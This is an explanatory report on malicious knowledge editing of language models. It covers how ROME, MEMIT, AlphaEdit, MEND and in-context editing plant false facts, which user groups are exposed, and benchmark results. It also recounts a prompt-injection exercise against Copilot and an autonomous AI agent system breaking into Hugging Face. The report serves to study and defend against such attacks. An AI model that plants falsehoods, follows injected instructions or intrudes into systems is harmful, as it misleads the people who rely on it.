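# Malicious editing of facts in large language models and whom it harms

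## Editing a stored fact, and the four groups it can harm

Knowledge editing is a set of techniques for changing a large language model's answers about one or a few facts without changing its other behaviour. Researchers developed them because facts go out of date and retraining a large model is expensive. A model whose training data stops before September 2022 will name Elizabeth II as the British monarch, and an edit can correct that within minutes. The same techniques can also insert false information. In *Position*, which relies on other people's experiments, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued that this makes editing a serious safety risk, and that the risk differs for people who build models, adapt them, use them or only read their output.

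### How a model holds a fact

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation runs through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that represents the text up to that point. The next layer turns this vector into a new one using the model's weights, which are numbers in large matrices. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the training text. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two small older models common in editing experiments, have 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights.

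A model has the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris only in the sense that it gives "Paris" the highest probability after the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The fact is not written out in any entry of those matrices. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), a paper on detecting edits, uses this example and the field's usual notation, in which a fact is a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, here (Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris). A prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model should supply the object. An edit replaces o with a new object o′, and it has worked if the model now answers o′.

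A model's owner makes a benign edit by correcting the Eiffel Tower's location from Lyon to Paris. An edit is malicious when it plants a false or harmful claim without the consent of the people who will rely on the model, such as changing the location from Paris to Rome without telling them. Both edits perform the same operation on the same kind of triple, and no step of the method depends on whether the new object is true. A misplaced landmark does little damage, but one experiment that Youssef and colleagues review planted the claim that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19.

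### Four measures of an edit

Papers on editing report up to four numbers. For the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they work as follows.

- Edit success is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the edited question. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" should now produce "Rome".
- Generalization is the share of reworded questions that also get the new answer. "Where would a tourist go to see the Eiffel Tower?" should produce "Rome" too.
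- Portability is the share of closely related questions that get an answer in line with the edit. The question may use another name for the subject, such as "la dame de fer", or it may need a further step: the river near the tower should now be the Tiber.
- Locality is the share of unrelated answers that the edit leaves unchanged. The Louvre should still be in Paris.

Each is an average over test questions that score 1 or 0. If F is the model before the edit and F′ the model after it, the formulas in *MindBridge* (2025), a paper on a memory-based editing method, come down to this:

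edit success = (number of edited triples with F′(s, r) = o′) / (number of edited triples)

locality = (number of unrelated triples with F′(s, r) = F(s, r)) / (number of unrelated triples)

Generalization applies the first formula to reworded questions. Locality, in this form, compares the model's answers before and after the edit, regardless of whether they are correct. A model that places the Louvre in Nice both times gets full marks for locality.

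An attacker planting a false fact wants the same high scores on generalization and locality as someone correcting an error. The edit must generalize because users phrase questions in their own way, and it must be local because strange answers to unrelated questions would expose it.

High edit success does not guarantee that an edit will work on other prompts. For *Has this Fact been Edited?*, researchers attempted 1,000 edits in each of 16 combinations of method, model and dataset. Depending on the combination, the new object was the most probable answer to a reworded prompt in 127 to 878 cases. Portability is even harder to achieve. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced that measure because several earlier studies had tested generalization with rewordings produced by machine translation into another language and back. SERAC, a method with near-perfect scores on the older measures,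 scored below 20 percent on all three kinds of portability question.

Locality can also fail when edit success is almost complete. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested malicious edits on Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. ROME, which rewrites weights directly, had 99 percent edit success, 58 percent portability and 42 percent locality, meaning that it changed more than half of the answers it should have left as they were. WISE, which keeps new facts in an added memory, scored 100, 99 and 100 percent on the same three measures. Youssef and colleagues had written that most editing methods leave unrelated facts alone, which was true of WISE in this test but not of ROME.

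Papers use different names for the same measure, and can use the same name for different tests. Youssef and colleagues write "efficacy" for edit success and "specificity" for locality. *CaseEdit* (2025) uses "reliability" for edit success and limits portability to questions that need further reasoning. Mao and colleagues count reworded questions towards edit success, as does the survey *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), so their figure for it already includes some generalization.

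### What the attacker needs

An attacker can work from either of two positions. The first is access to the weights. A company that keeps a model closed runs it on its own machines, and users see only the answers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and adjust them, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains, and then publish the result. On Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, uploading one takes a single line of code, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* says the process includes no validation or testing. Youssef and colleagues imagine an attacker who offers a model that is better at summarising news. The improvement may be real, so a user who checks for it will find it, but the model can also contain a handful of malicious edits.

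In the second position, the attacker has access to the prompt of a model that somebody else hosts. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adds text to the user's messages on their way to the model, changing its answer about one fact. This in-context edit lasts only as long as the added text stays in the prompt, whereas a change to the weights is carried into every copy of the model. In-context edits can still be very effective. With a method of this kind called IKE, Mao and colleagues got GPT-4 to reproduce 93 percent of the planted facts and DeepSeek-R1 to reproduce 91 percent. Both models are older than the ones companies now host, and the benchmark has no figures for newer ones.

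Neither position requires the original training data or the means to train a model. In the comparison by Youssef and colleagues, ROME needs one example to change one fact and alters a single matrix in one layer, while full fine-tuning needs thousands of examples and updates every weight. They add that a closed model is safe only if the employees who can access its weights are trustworthy.

Some related attacks are easy to confuse with editing. Poisoning of training data happens earlier, when an attacker adds bad text to the material a model learns from. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Twitter users did this to the chatbot Tay. Ordinary fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, so it tends to shift the model's behaviour across a whole task, whereas an edit targets one fact. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text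 that a model will read, to change what the model does.

These distinctions are sometimes slight. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a model on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that outsiders could exploit. The work took about an hour and cost under 100 dollars. She changed the model's behavior rather than a single fact, but her result weakens the argument that editing is unusually cheap. Prompt injection can also deliver a false fact. In an August 2024 exercise recorded by MITRE ATLAS, researchers from the security firm Zenity sent an email containing false bank details and hidden instructions, and Microsoft 365 Copilot passed the details on to a user who wanted to make a transfer.

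### Creators, finetuners, direct users and indirect users

Youssef and colleagues divide the people a malicious edit can affect into four groups by technical skill and resources, which largely determine what each group can inspect.

| Group | What they do | What they can inspect | On whom they depend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Build models from scratch | Weights, training data, records of the training | Their own staff |
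| Finetuners | Adapt an existing model to a field such as programming | The base model's weights and their own data, seldom the data behind the base model | The creator, and whoever published the copy they downloaded |
| Direct users | Run a model on their own machines or query it over a network | The answers, and the weights if they run the model themselves | Creators, finetuners and the platform that hosts the model |
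| Indirect users | Read or use what direct users make with a model | The finished text or software | Direct users, and everyone on whom those depend |

Most creators are companies with large computing resources. An outsider can hardly edit a model inside such a company, though an employee could. Once a creator publishes the weights, however, outsiders can alter a copy and distribute it. People who rely on the altered copy get false answers, and the creator's reputation suffers even though its own copy is intact.

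Finetuners have fewer resources and usually start from somebody else's weights. Youssef and colleagues argue that finetuned models attract attackers because a model made for one profession lets them target its members directly. For example, someone could alter a coding model to introduce security holes, which would harm the careers of the developers who use it and leave their customers with compromised software.

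Youssef and colleagues describe direct users as people who prefer open-weight models to products such as ChatGPT, often because they handle sensitive material. A typical example is a journalist who runs a model on a laptop to keep sources confidential. Such users have all of the model's weights but usually don't know how to interpret them. People who type questions into ChatGPT are also direct users in the ordinary sense, but they can judge the model only by its answers.

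Indirect users do not use the model themselves. They read an article that a journalist wrote with its help, or install a program that a developer built with it, and they may not know that a model was involved. They cannot rephrase the question to check whether the answer stays the same. They can also pass on what they read to their friends.

One person can belong to several groups. A programmer who finetunes a model at work can be an indirect user when reading the news at home, and a finetuner who downloads a base model depends on its publisher much as a direct user does. Youssef and colleagues rate vulnerability as low for creators and finetuners, medium for direct users and high for indirect users. They base these ratings on reasoning about skills and resources, not on measurements.

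### The public record

Searches of public sources up to 4 December 2026 found no malicious factual edits outside research demonstrations. The best-known demonstration is Mithril Security's *PoisonGPT*.

Real attackers do use model-sharing platforms, and the cases on record involve malicious code or instructions. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that the security firm HiddenLayer found in May 2026. It imitated an OpenAI release, copied its description almost word for word, and installed a program that steals data from Windows computers. It had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The MITRE ATLAS catalogue lists as a real incident a set of Hugging Face models that gave an attacker control of the victim's machine when loaded. It marks as exercises two cases that come closer to tampering with a model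 itself. In one, a researcher set up accounts in the names of real companies. Employees who thought the accounts were genuine joined them and uploaded models, which he could then have replaced. In the other, the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private software stores exposed on the internet, some containing AI models. Outsiders could have written to about 70 percent of the stores.

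In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, while the company was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customer data.

The widest search of the platform so far, in November 2026, covered 3.27 million public repositories. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that the security specialist Düzgün found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads between them. Some had a Windows virus attached to the model file after the weights, and others carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents run a malicious script. Düzgün later released a tool that looks for hidden programs and suspicious instructions without running the model. It can also produce a cleaned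 copy of a file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a factual edit in them would survive.

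## How editing methods change a fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) edits a fact in a language model by making one small change to one weight matrix. Most later locate-and-edit methods build on it. Meng, Bau and colleagues presented ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) as a tool for studying how language models store facts. They first looked for where in the model a fact comes from, then tested whether changing the weights there would change the fact.

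### Finding the layer

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's hidden state. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL three times on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" to find out which of these contributions make the model predict "Seattle".

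1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, the answer depends on information in that state.

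They call this causal tracing. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came from the MLPs, whose contribution at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

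ROME uses one layer per model, chosen from the averaged traces, so an editor doesn't have to repeat the trace for every fact. The default for GPT-J is layer 6, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

It is less clear that the trace shows the best place to edit. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at each layer of GPT-2 XL, the edits generalized best around layer 18, close to the peak of the trace. But *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) cites *Does Localization Inform Editing?* for the finding that restoring hidden states gives limited insight into which layer to edit. Both results can hold if the middle layers are good for editing on average but the trace of a particular fact is little help in choosing the layer for that fact. ROME could then work well even if its account of where facts are stored is partly wrong.

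### Rewriting one matrix

The first of an MLP's two matrices, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns the hidden state into a vector k. The second matrix, W, multiplies k to give v = Wk, which the model adds to the hidden state. ROME treats W as a store of key-value pairs, in which the key k identifies the subject and the value v holds what the model has learned about it. If the columns of K are the stored keys and the columns of V are the matching values, then WK ≈ V. Because all the pairs are stored in the same numbers, changing W for one key can also change the values it returns for other keys.

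Suppose the edit is to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. ROME needs three things.

- The key k* stands for the subject. ROME runs several texts ending in "Eiffel Tower" through the model, records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name, and takes the average, so that the key depends less on the words before the name.
- The value v* stands for the new fact. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's normal output at that token. The weights stay fixed during this search. A penalty discourages any change in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
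- The new matrix W′ must return v* for k* exactly, while changing the values of all other keys as little as possible.

The last problem has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C = KKᵀ is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean). It measures how often and how strongly the stored keys point in each direction. Nobody can list every key that a model acquired in training, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The vector Λ is the value W should return minus the value it returns now, divided by a number chosen so that the edited W returns the new value exactly.

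The change to W is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector. A matrix with this pattern is rank-one, which gives the method its name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the pattern can also help an investigator find the edited layer.

### An example with two numbers

Real keys have thousands of entries, but this example uses two to keep the calculation simple. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let C = diag(2, 1), which results if the stored keys are (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) once. The subject's key is k* = (1, 1), and the edit should make W return v* = (1, 3) for that key.

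C⁻¹k* = (1/2, 1)

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 1/2 + 1 = 3/2

v* − Wk* = (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2)

Λ = (0, 2) / (3/2) = (0, 4/3)

The update Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (2/3, 4/3). Adding it to the identity gives W′ the rows (1, 0) and (2/3, 7/3). As a check, W′k* = (1, 2/3 + 7/3) = (1, 3).

The edit shifts the value of any other key k by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. For the key (2, −1), that number is 1/2 · 2 − 1 = 0, so W′ still returns (2, −1). The key (1, 0) now returns (1, 2/3), a shift of 2/3, and (0, 1) returns (0, 7/3), a shift of 4/3. Because of C, the value for the more common key, (1, 0), shifts half as far as the value for the rarer one. If ROME did not use C, both values would shift by 1, and the squared errors over the three stored keys would add up to 3 instead of 8/3.

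The same arithmetic explains how a ROME edit can affect unrelated facts. The edit leaves the layer's output for a key unchanged only if the key's dot product with C⁻¹k* is zero. If the key for the Louvre resembles the key for the Eiffel Tower, the edit also shifts the output for the Louvre partly towards Rome.

Meng and colleagues measured this with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts they compiled. An edit succeeds on CounterFact if the new object becomes more probable than the true one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. This is a looser test than requiring the model to give the new answer, and a model damaged enough to guess at random would still score about 50 percent. ROME, making one edit at a time to GPT-2 XL, scored 100 percent on edit success and 96 percent on generalization. Locality, tested on similar subjects such as other landmarks in the same city, was 75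 percent, compared with 78 percent for the unedited model. Mao and colleagues found much lower locality for ROME, though they used a different model and a different test.

These scores don't show that ROME changes only one fact at a time, and in only one direction. For example, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with a restrained form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they tended to find it less fluent.

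### Editing thousands of facts at once

ROME breaks down when someone uses it to edit many facts in a row. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that it worked well on GPT-J up to 10 edits and had begun to degrade by 32. Their alternative, MEMIT, inserts a whole list of triples at once. The list must not contain contradictions, such as two different sports for the same athlete.

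For each fact, MEMIT first computes the hidden state that would make the model give the new answer, much as ROME computes v*. It then spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J) so that no single matrix has to change very much. It edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the present hidden state and the desired one. Because a change in one layer affects all the later ones, MEMIT then recalculates the hidden states before editing layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap. It continues this way through layer 8, where it closes the rest.

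Within each layer, MEMIT gives up ROME's demand that every new key return its new value exactly. It looks instead for the change Δ that makes the total squared error over old and new pairs as small as possible:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and R is the difference between their desired values and the ones W currently returns. C₀ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a weight, and a larger weight preserves old facts better but makes the new ones fit less closely. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as versions of one objective, in which ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly and MEMIT uses least squares to balance new facts against old ones.

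In the two-number example, with C₀ = diag(2, 1) and the same k* and v*, MEMIT's formula adds (2/5, 4/5) to the second row of W, where ROME added (2/3, 4/3). The output for the edited key is now (1, 11/5), only three fifths of the way to the target, but the output for the key (1, 0) shifts by 2/5 instead of 2/3.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, MEMIT had 99 percent edit success, 89 percent generalization and 74 percent locality, compared with 84 percent locality for the unedited model. ROME scored 50 percent on all three, which is chance level. MEMIT did nearly as well on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. But ROME generalized better when there were only a few edits, and Meng and colleagues think this is because ROME requires an exact match.

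MEMIT has more trouble when edits arrive one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested MEMIT on GPT-J by making one edit at a time, drawing on 2,000 CounterFact facts. Locality declined continuously, as each new edit did a little more damage to facts it should have left unchanged. Still, ROME forgot almost three times as many of its own earlier edits as MEMIT did, and it was more prone to single edits that disable the whole model.

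These limits matter most to someone who wants to keep a model up to date for years or plant falsehoods in bulk. They give little protection against an attacker who plants only a few facts, since ROME itself remained reliable for about ten. The next section covers how far such a fact affects the model's other answers.

### Steering edits away from stored facts

AlphaEdit tries to prevent this gradual damage. ROME and MEMIT both balance new facts against old ones, but Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaEdit* that in practice these methods favor the new ones. AlphaEdit finds the directions that the stored keys don't use and allows changes only in those directions.

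Let K₀ hold the keys of the facts to preserve. AlphaEdit computes a projection matrix P that removes from any proposed change Δ the part that would act on those keys, so that ΔPK₀ = 0. It follows that (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, meaning that every preserved key returns the same value as before. The formula for the change resembles MEMIT's:

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to preserve, and the identity matrix I keeps the change small. P replaces C₀. Because P depends only on the stored facts, an editor computes it once and reuses it for every later edit. Fang and colleagues describe the addition to MEMIT as a single line of code.

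AlphaEdit needs directions that no stored key uses. The matrix C = diag(2, 1) from the example has none, since the stored keys cover both directions, so AlphaEdit could change nothing. If the only stored key were (1, 0), the second direction would be free. Ignoring the term that keeps changes small, AlphaEdit could then give W′ the rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). The key (1, 1) would return (1, 3) as required, and the output for (1, 0) would not change.

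In a large matrix, the stored keys use almost every direction, though many only slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, is at most 0.01. They also estimate K₀ from about 100,000 Wikipedia triples. The proof that preserved facts stay the same thus applies to a sample of facts, and only approximately in practice.

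The results fit this reading. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

| CounterFact score after 2,000 edits | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 8% | 11% | 89% |
| ROME | 64% | 61% | 49% |
| MEMIT | 66% | 65% | 52% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 94% | 68% |

AlphaEdit did far better than the other methods, but its locality still fell by more than 20 points, so its guarantee evidently doesn't cover all the neighbours of an edited subject. ROME's 64 percent is only 14 points above what guessing would score. On zsRE, a question-answering set on which the MEMIT paper counts an answer as correct only if the model ranks it most probable, ROME scored 2 percent in the same comparison, MEMIT 35 and AlphaEdit 94. AlphaEdit's advantage also depends on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.6 percent edit success on CounterFact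 and AlphaEdit 99.8.

The independent *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, June 2026) obtained almost the same edit success, generalization and locality on the three original models. On other models, the results varied. AlphaEdit had 99.8 percent edit success on Qwen2.5-3B after 2,000 edits, but 45 percent on Gemma-2 and 49 percent on Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the design of Gemma-2 and Phi-3 is responsible. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, so a change to W no longer has the effect expected from the formula. Phi-3 merges matrices that older models keep separate. The evidence on Phi-3 is weak, though, because it already scored 46 percent before any editing, which suggests that the test barely distinguished between the two answers.

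Suresh and Hariharan also continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, edit success had fallen to 48 or 49 percent on all four models they tracked. At 10,000, GPT-J was back at 98 percent, and Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether the model had recovered or the evaluation was at fault. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1. At the original scale of 2,000 edits, the edited models produced incoherent text while their edit success stayed near 99 percent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code had caused this. Either way, a high score on CounterFact does not guarantee that the model can still write coherently.

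### Training a second network to make the edits

Meta-learning methods learn from examples how to edit. MEND, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) presented in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, starts with the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning computes from a question and the desired answer. The gradient is a matrix of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to make that answer more probable. Applying the gradient for one example directly tends to make the model learn that exact wording and get other things wrong. MEND passes the gradient through a second network, which turns it into a more targeted change.

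The difficulty is size. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the gradient has 100 million entries, too many for a small network to process. But the gradient from a single token is always a column δ multiplied by a row uᵀ, where u is the input to the matrix and δ describes the desired change in its output. The second network therefore needs only the 20,000 numbers in u and δ. It returns modified versions ũ and δ̃, and the edited matrix is

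W̃ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

where α is a step size that MEND also learns. If the example contains several tokens, MEND adds up their changes.

Before it can make any edits, the second network needs training. Each training step uses an edit, a rewording of it and an unrelated input. MEND makes the edit and computes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

L = 0.1 · Lₑ + Lₗₒ꜀

Lₑ is small if the edited model gives the new answer to the reworded question. Lₗₒ꜀ is small if the edited model's predictions on the unrelated input match those of the original model. The network learns to make edits that generalize and stay local, whereas ROME uses a formula for both. For GPT-style models, Mitchell and colleagues built a training set of about 68,000 editing examples. Training took less than a day on one GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI models), even for models with more than 10 billion weights.

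On GPT-J, MEND had 88 percent edit success, compared with 80 percent for fine-tuning, with reworded inputs included in both figures. It did less well at leaving other facts unchanged in the harder tests that Meng and colleagues ran for ROME. When they used MEND to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model also described an unrelated physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical researcher. After the same edit with ROME, the model still placed Millikan in astronomy, as it had before.

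MEND also works poorly for large numbers of edits. For a batch, it computes a separate change for each edit and adds the changes together. On BART-base, a small model with 139 million weights, edit success fell from 98 percent for one edit to 67 percent for 125. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues saw a rapid decline at just 6 edits, and the edits had stopped working long before the number reached 1,000. Editing in sequence causes a different problem, because the second network was trained to edit one particular set of weights. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that the network gets worse as edits move the model away from those weights, until it can no longer edit at all.

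MALMEN, the method that Tan and colleagues proposed, deals with the batches. They argue that the separate changes can cancel one another out when MEND adds them. Changes can also pile up. If two tokens have the same key and the network proposes to move its value by 1 for each of them, the sum moves it by 2. MALMEN looks for one change S that has nearly the intended effect on every key:

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

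U contains the keys, D contains the intended change in each value, and λ is a number that keeps the calculation stable. For the two identical keys, S moves the value by about 1. MEMIT uses the same least-squares idea, but in MALMEN a trained network proposes the changes. MALMEN also runs the language model and this network separately, so thousands of facts don't have to fit into memory together.

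MALMEN used the same network design as MEND but could edit hundreds of times more facts, and it outperformed MEMIT in Tan and colleagues' own tests. It doesn't solve the problem of editing in sequence, because the second network still needs retraining after a few rounds of updates. Tan and colleagues therefore make each round large enough to justify the retraining.

### Leaving the weights alone

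Damage to stored facts builds up because all these methods write into the same matrices. Memory-based methods avoid this by keeping new facts in an added store. SERAC, as Tan and colleagues describe it, saves each edit in an explicit memory. For each question, a classifier estimates whether it falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a separate model answers using the question and that edit. If not, the original model answers as before. GRACE and WISE also store new facts in a cache, which the model uses when a question is related to one of those facts.

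The original weights remain intact however many edits the store contains. The weak point is deciding which questions an edit covers. If the classifier is too strict, a question about "la dame de fer" goes to the original model, which answers that the tower is in Paris, while a classifier that is too lenient applies the edit to questions about the Louvre. SERAC's poor portability shows how hard it is to apply edits beyond simple rewordings, although WISE did far better in the test by Mao and colleagues.

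A memory-based edit also works only if the memory store and the mechanism that uses it accompany the model. A ROME or MEMIT edit needs no extra components, because the edited matrix has the same shape as the original and loads with the same software.

IKE, short for in-context knowledge editing, puts the new fact into the prompt, together with examples that show the model how to use it. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) denotes the user's question by p(s, r) and the added text by p_IKE(s, r, o′). The edit succeeds if the new answer, o′, is the most probable answer to the two joined together. Youssef and colleagues class IKE as a memory-based method because it keeps the new fact outside the weights.

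In-context edits are easy to write because the fact can take any form. ROME and MEMIT need a subject, a relation and an object, whereas the method in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) just places new facts in front of the question. However, the added text must accompany every question, and it can be long. Youssef and colleagues count 33 examples in the text IKE adds for one fact.

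Two papers from 2026 aim to make in-context edits shorter and more precise. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* tries to replace the long prompt with a much shorter one that has the same effect. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* keeps the retrieved examples and uses reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results) to balance edit success, generalization and locality. Its standard for generalization is stricter than that of most earlier papers because it includes questions whose answers depend logically on the edited fact.

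### What an edit costs

Much of the case for treating editing as a special danger rests on its low cost. Youssef and colleagues compared editing in 2025 with full fine-tuning and with cheaper forms of fine-tuning such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set. DoRA is a variant of LoRA. These are some of their figures:

| Method | Examples needed | Weights added | Original weights changed | Training needed |
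|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Thousands | None | 100% | Yes |
| LoRA, DoRA | Hundreds | About 1% | None | Yes |
| MEND | 1 | None | Up to 4% | Yes, for the second network |
| MALMEN | 1 | None | Up to 7% | Yes, for the second network |
| ROME | 1 | None | Up to 1% | No |
| MEMIT | 1 | None | Up to 3.4% | No |
| IKE | 33 | None | None | No |

The column of examples overstates how much more data fine-tuning needs. LoRA and full fine-tuning need hundreds or thousands of examples to adapt a model to a task, but planting one fact can take far fewer. In the ROME experiments, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on a single false fact at a time and got 100 percent edit success and 97 percent generalization, but the damage was severe, with locality at 10 percent. When they limited how far the weights could move, locality rose to 79 percent but generalization fell to 48 percent.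 ROME scored 99 percent on generalization and 79 percent on locality. An attacker with one example can therefore plant a fact by fine-tuning too, but editing has the advantage of leaving the rest of the model working normally.

The count of one example also excludes the data that some methods need beforehand. MEND trains on tens of thousands of editing examples before its first edit, and ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need a large sample of ordinary text to estimate the stored keys. Getting this text is a small obstacle in practice, because Wikipedia is public and the same sample can be used for every later edit to the same model.

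The best-known figures on speed are from 2024. Youssef and colleagues cite them from work by Wang and colleagues, who edited 10 facts in LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. MEND took less than 7 seconds, excluding the time to train its second network, and MEMIT took almost 170. MEND therefore saves about 16 seconds per fact. If training takes a full day, the upper limit that Mitchell and colleagues gave, MEND has to make about 5,300 edits to make up for that time. By then the weights would have moved far from those it had learned to edit. MEMIT is faster for someone who has no trained MEND and wants to change ten facts.

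The order of methods by speed changes for larger jobs. In 2022, Meng and colleagues timed 10,000 edits on GPT-J. MEND took 98 seconds, fine-tuning about 29 minutes, MEMIT 7.4 hours and ROME 12.3 hours. However, MEND's edits had almost no effect at that scale, and the fine-tuned model could no longer write normal text. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) gives similar times for 10,000 MEMIT edits, about 9 hours for GPT-J and 3.6 hours for a LLaMA model that ran at lower numerical precision. These times work out to about one to three seconds per fact, well below the 17 seconds in the test with ten facts, so the time per edit depends heavily on the batch size and the set-up.

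Youssef and colleagues add that editing requires no extra weights and doesn't slow the model's answers, which makes an edited model hard to tell from the original. This is true of methods that rewrite the weights, but SERAC needs a classifier and a second model, and IKE makes every prompt longer.

None of these timings comes from a model of the size that leading companies now offer. The models tested needed only modest equipment. In the MEMIT paper, the GPT-J experiments fitted on a single workstation graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and the GPT-NeoX experiments needed two.

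## What a planted falsehood does to a model's answers

A model with a planted falsehood usually repeats it when asked about the edited fact directly. It does so much less reliably when the fact is one step in a longer chain of reasoning, or when someone disputes the answer. Edits also change answers they should not affect, and scores on general benchmarks barely reflect this.

### Direct questions about the planted claim

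In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of planting falsehoods in five open-weight models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights and some safety training. The methods were ROME, fine-tuning a single layer, and an in-context edit that put the claim in the prompt.

Their dataset, EditAttack, contains 868 commonsense falsehoods, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and 100 specialist ones, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". It also has 127 stereotypes. An earlier, longer version of the paper, *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024), explains that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the falsehoods, and that people and other models then selected the ones that were factually misleading. The experiments used 100 of the commonsense falsehoods and all of the specialist falsehoods and stereotypes. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the planted claim in meaning,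 which is a harder test than the one in CounterFact.

These are the results for Llama3-8B, with the commonsense score first and the specialist score second:

| Method | Edit success | Generalization | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90% / 52% | 70% / 47% | 72% / 29% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 88% / 67% | 72% / 62% | 86% / 62% |
| In-context edit | 76% / 60% | 65% / 61% | 66% / 33% |

Before editing, the model gave the planted answer to about 1 percent of the commonsense questions, so nearly all of the planted answers it gave after editing were due to the edits.

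Chen and colleagues conclude that specialist falsehoods tend to be harder to plant than commonsense ones. The pattern is clear for Llama3-8B but not for the other models. Commonsense falsehoods had the higher edit success rate in nine of the 15 combinations of method and model, and specialist falsehoods in the other six. With ROME on Vicuna-7B, for example, specialist edits succeeded 80 percent of the time and commonsense edits 75 percent.

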